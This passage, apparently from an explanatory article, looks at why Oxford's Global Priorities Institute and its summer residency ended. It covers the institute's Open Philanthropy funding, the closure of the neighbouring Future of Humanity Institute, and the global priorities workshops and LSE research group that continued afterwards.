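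The available information on GPI's funding doesn't supply one. GPI's largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, which had supported it from its early years. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, records a further grant of £2,391,333 over four years for general support, made some time after April 2020. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operational costs. Later that year it recommended two more grants for the same purpose, totalling £2,395,000, which brought the total for 2023 to £4.46 million.

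No later grant is known, but Open Philanthropy did not publish how long the 2023 money was meant to last. Vivalt warned in 2024 against judging GPI's finances from the dates of these grants, because GPI had other funders, grants could pay for work many years ahead, and the published dates did not match when GPI applied for the money or received it. The grants were for the institute as a whole. Nobody has published what the summer programme cost, and the Forethought Foundation, not GPI, paid the stipends.

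Another possible explanation comes from GPI's neighbour, the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study risks to humanity's survival, and it belonged to the same Faculty of Philosophy and had offices in the same building as GPI. In an account quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. It said the faculty stopped it from raising funds and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so.

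GPI kept recruiting after the freeze on its neighbour, the Future of Humanity Institute, began. Three new postdoctoral philosophers, including Bales, joined GPI between August 2021 and January 2022, so the faculty was evidently treating the two institutes differently at that time. Its attitude to GPI could have changed later, but there is no public evidence that it did, and the Future of Humanity Institute's account of its own closure can't be taken as an account of GPI's.

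### What continued in Oxford

Vivalt had argued in 2024 that GPI's influence would eventually have to come mainly from researchers elsewhere. Universities tend not to hire many people with the same specialism, so academics in a small field are scattered and meet through workshops and joint projects. Vivalt saw it as a sign of maturity that other institutions now produced most global priorities research. If so, the field could keep producing papers without GPI. A summer residency is harder to sustain without it, because somebody has to house the visitors and set aside a month to supervise them.

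The workshops continued after the institute closed. The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research met on 23 and 24 June 2026 at Oxford's Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. Its PhilEvents page lists two organisers, both from Oxford University, and 23 speakers, but no funder. Five of the speakers were from Oxford, three were from the London School of Economics, and others came from as far away as Hong Kong and Western Australia.

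The workshop's subject was narrower than before. For the 14th workshop, two years earlier, GPI had described global priorities research as connected with philosophy, economics and psychology. The 2026 organisers promised talks on philosophical questions only. Their examples were transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) and the ethical problems it is likely to raise, how much weight to give to effects on different kinds of minds, and how the long-term future bears on present decisions. Anyone could apply to attend, so a doctoral student might still have got in. But two days of talks left no time to develop a project under supervision, as participants had done in the ECCP.

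The London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) has also announced a Global Priorities Research Group for philosophical research on how individuals and institutions should allocate their resources. This is close to GPI's original question, although LSE has not presented the group as GPI's successor. There is no public record that LSE, the organisers of the Oxford workshop or anyone else has set up a residency for early-career researchers to replace GPI's.
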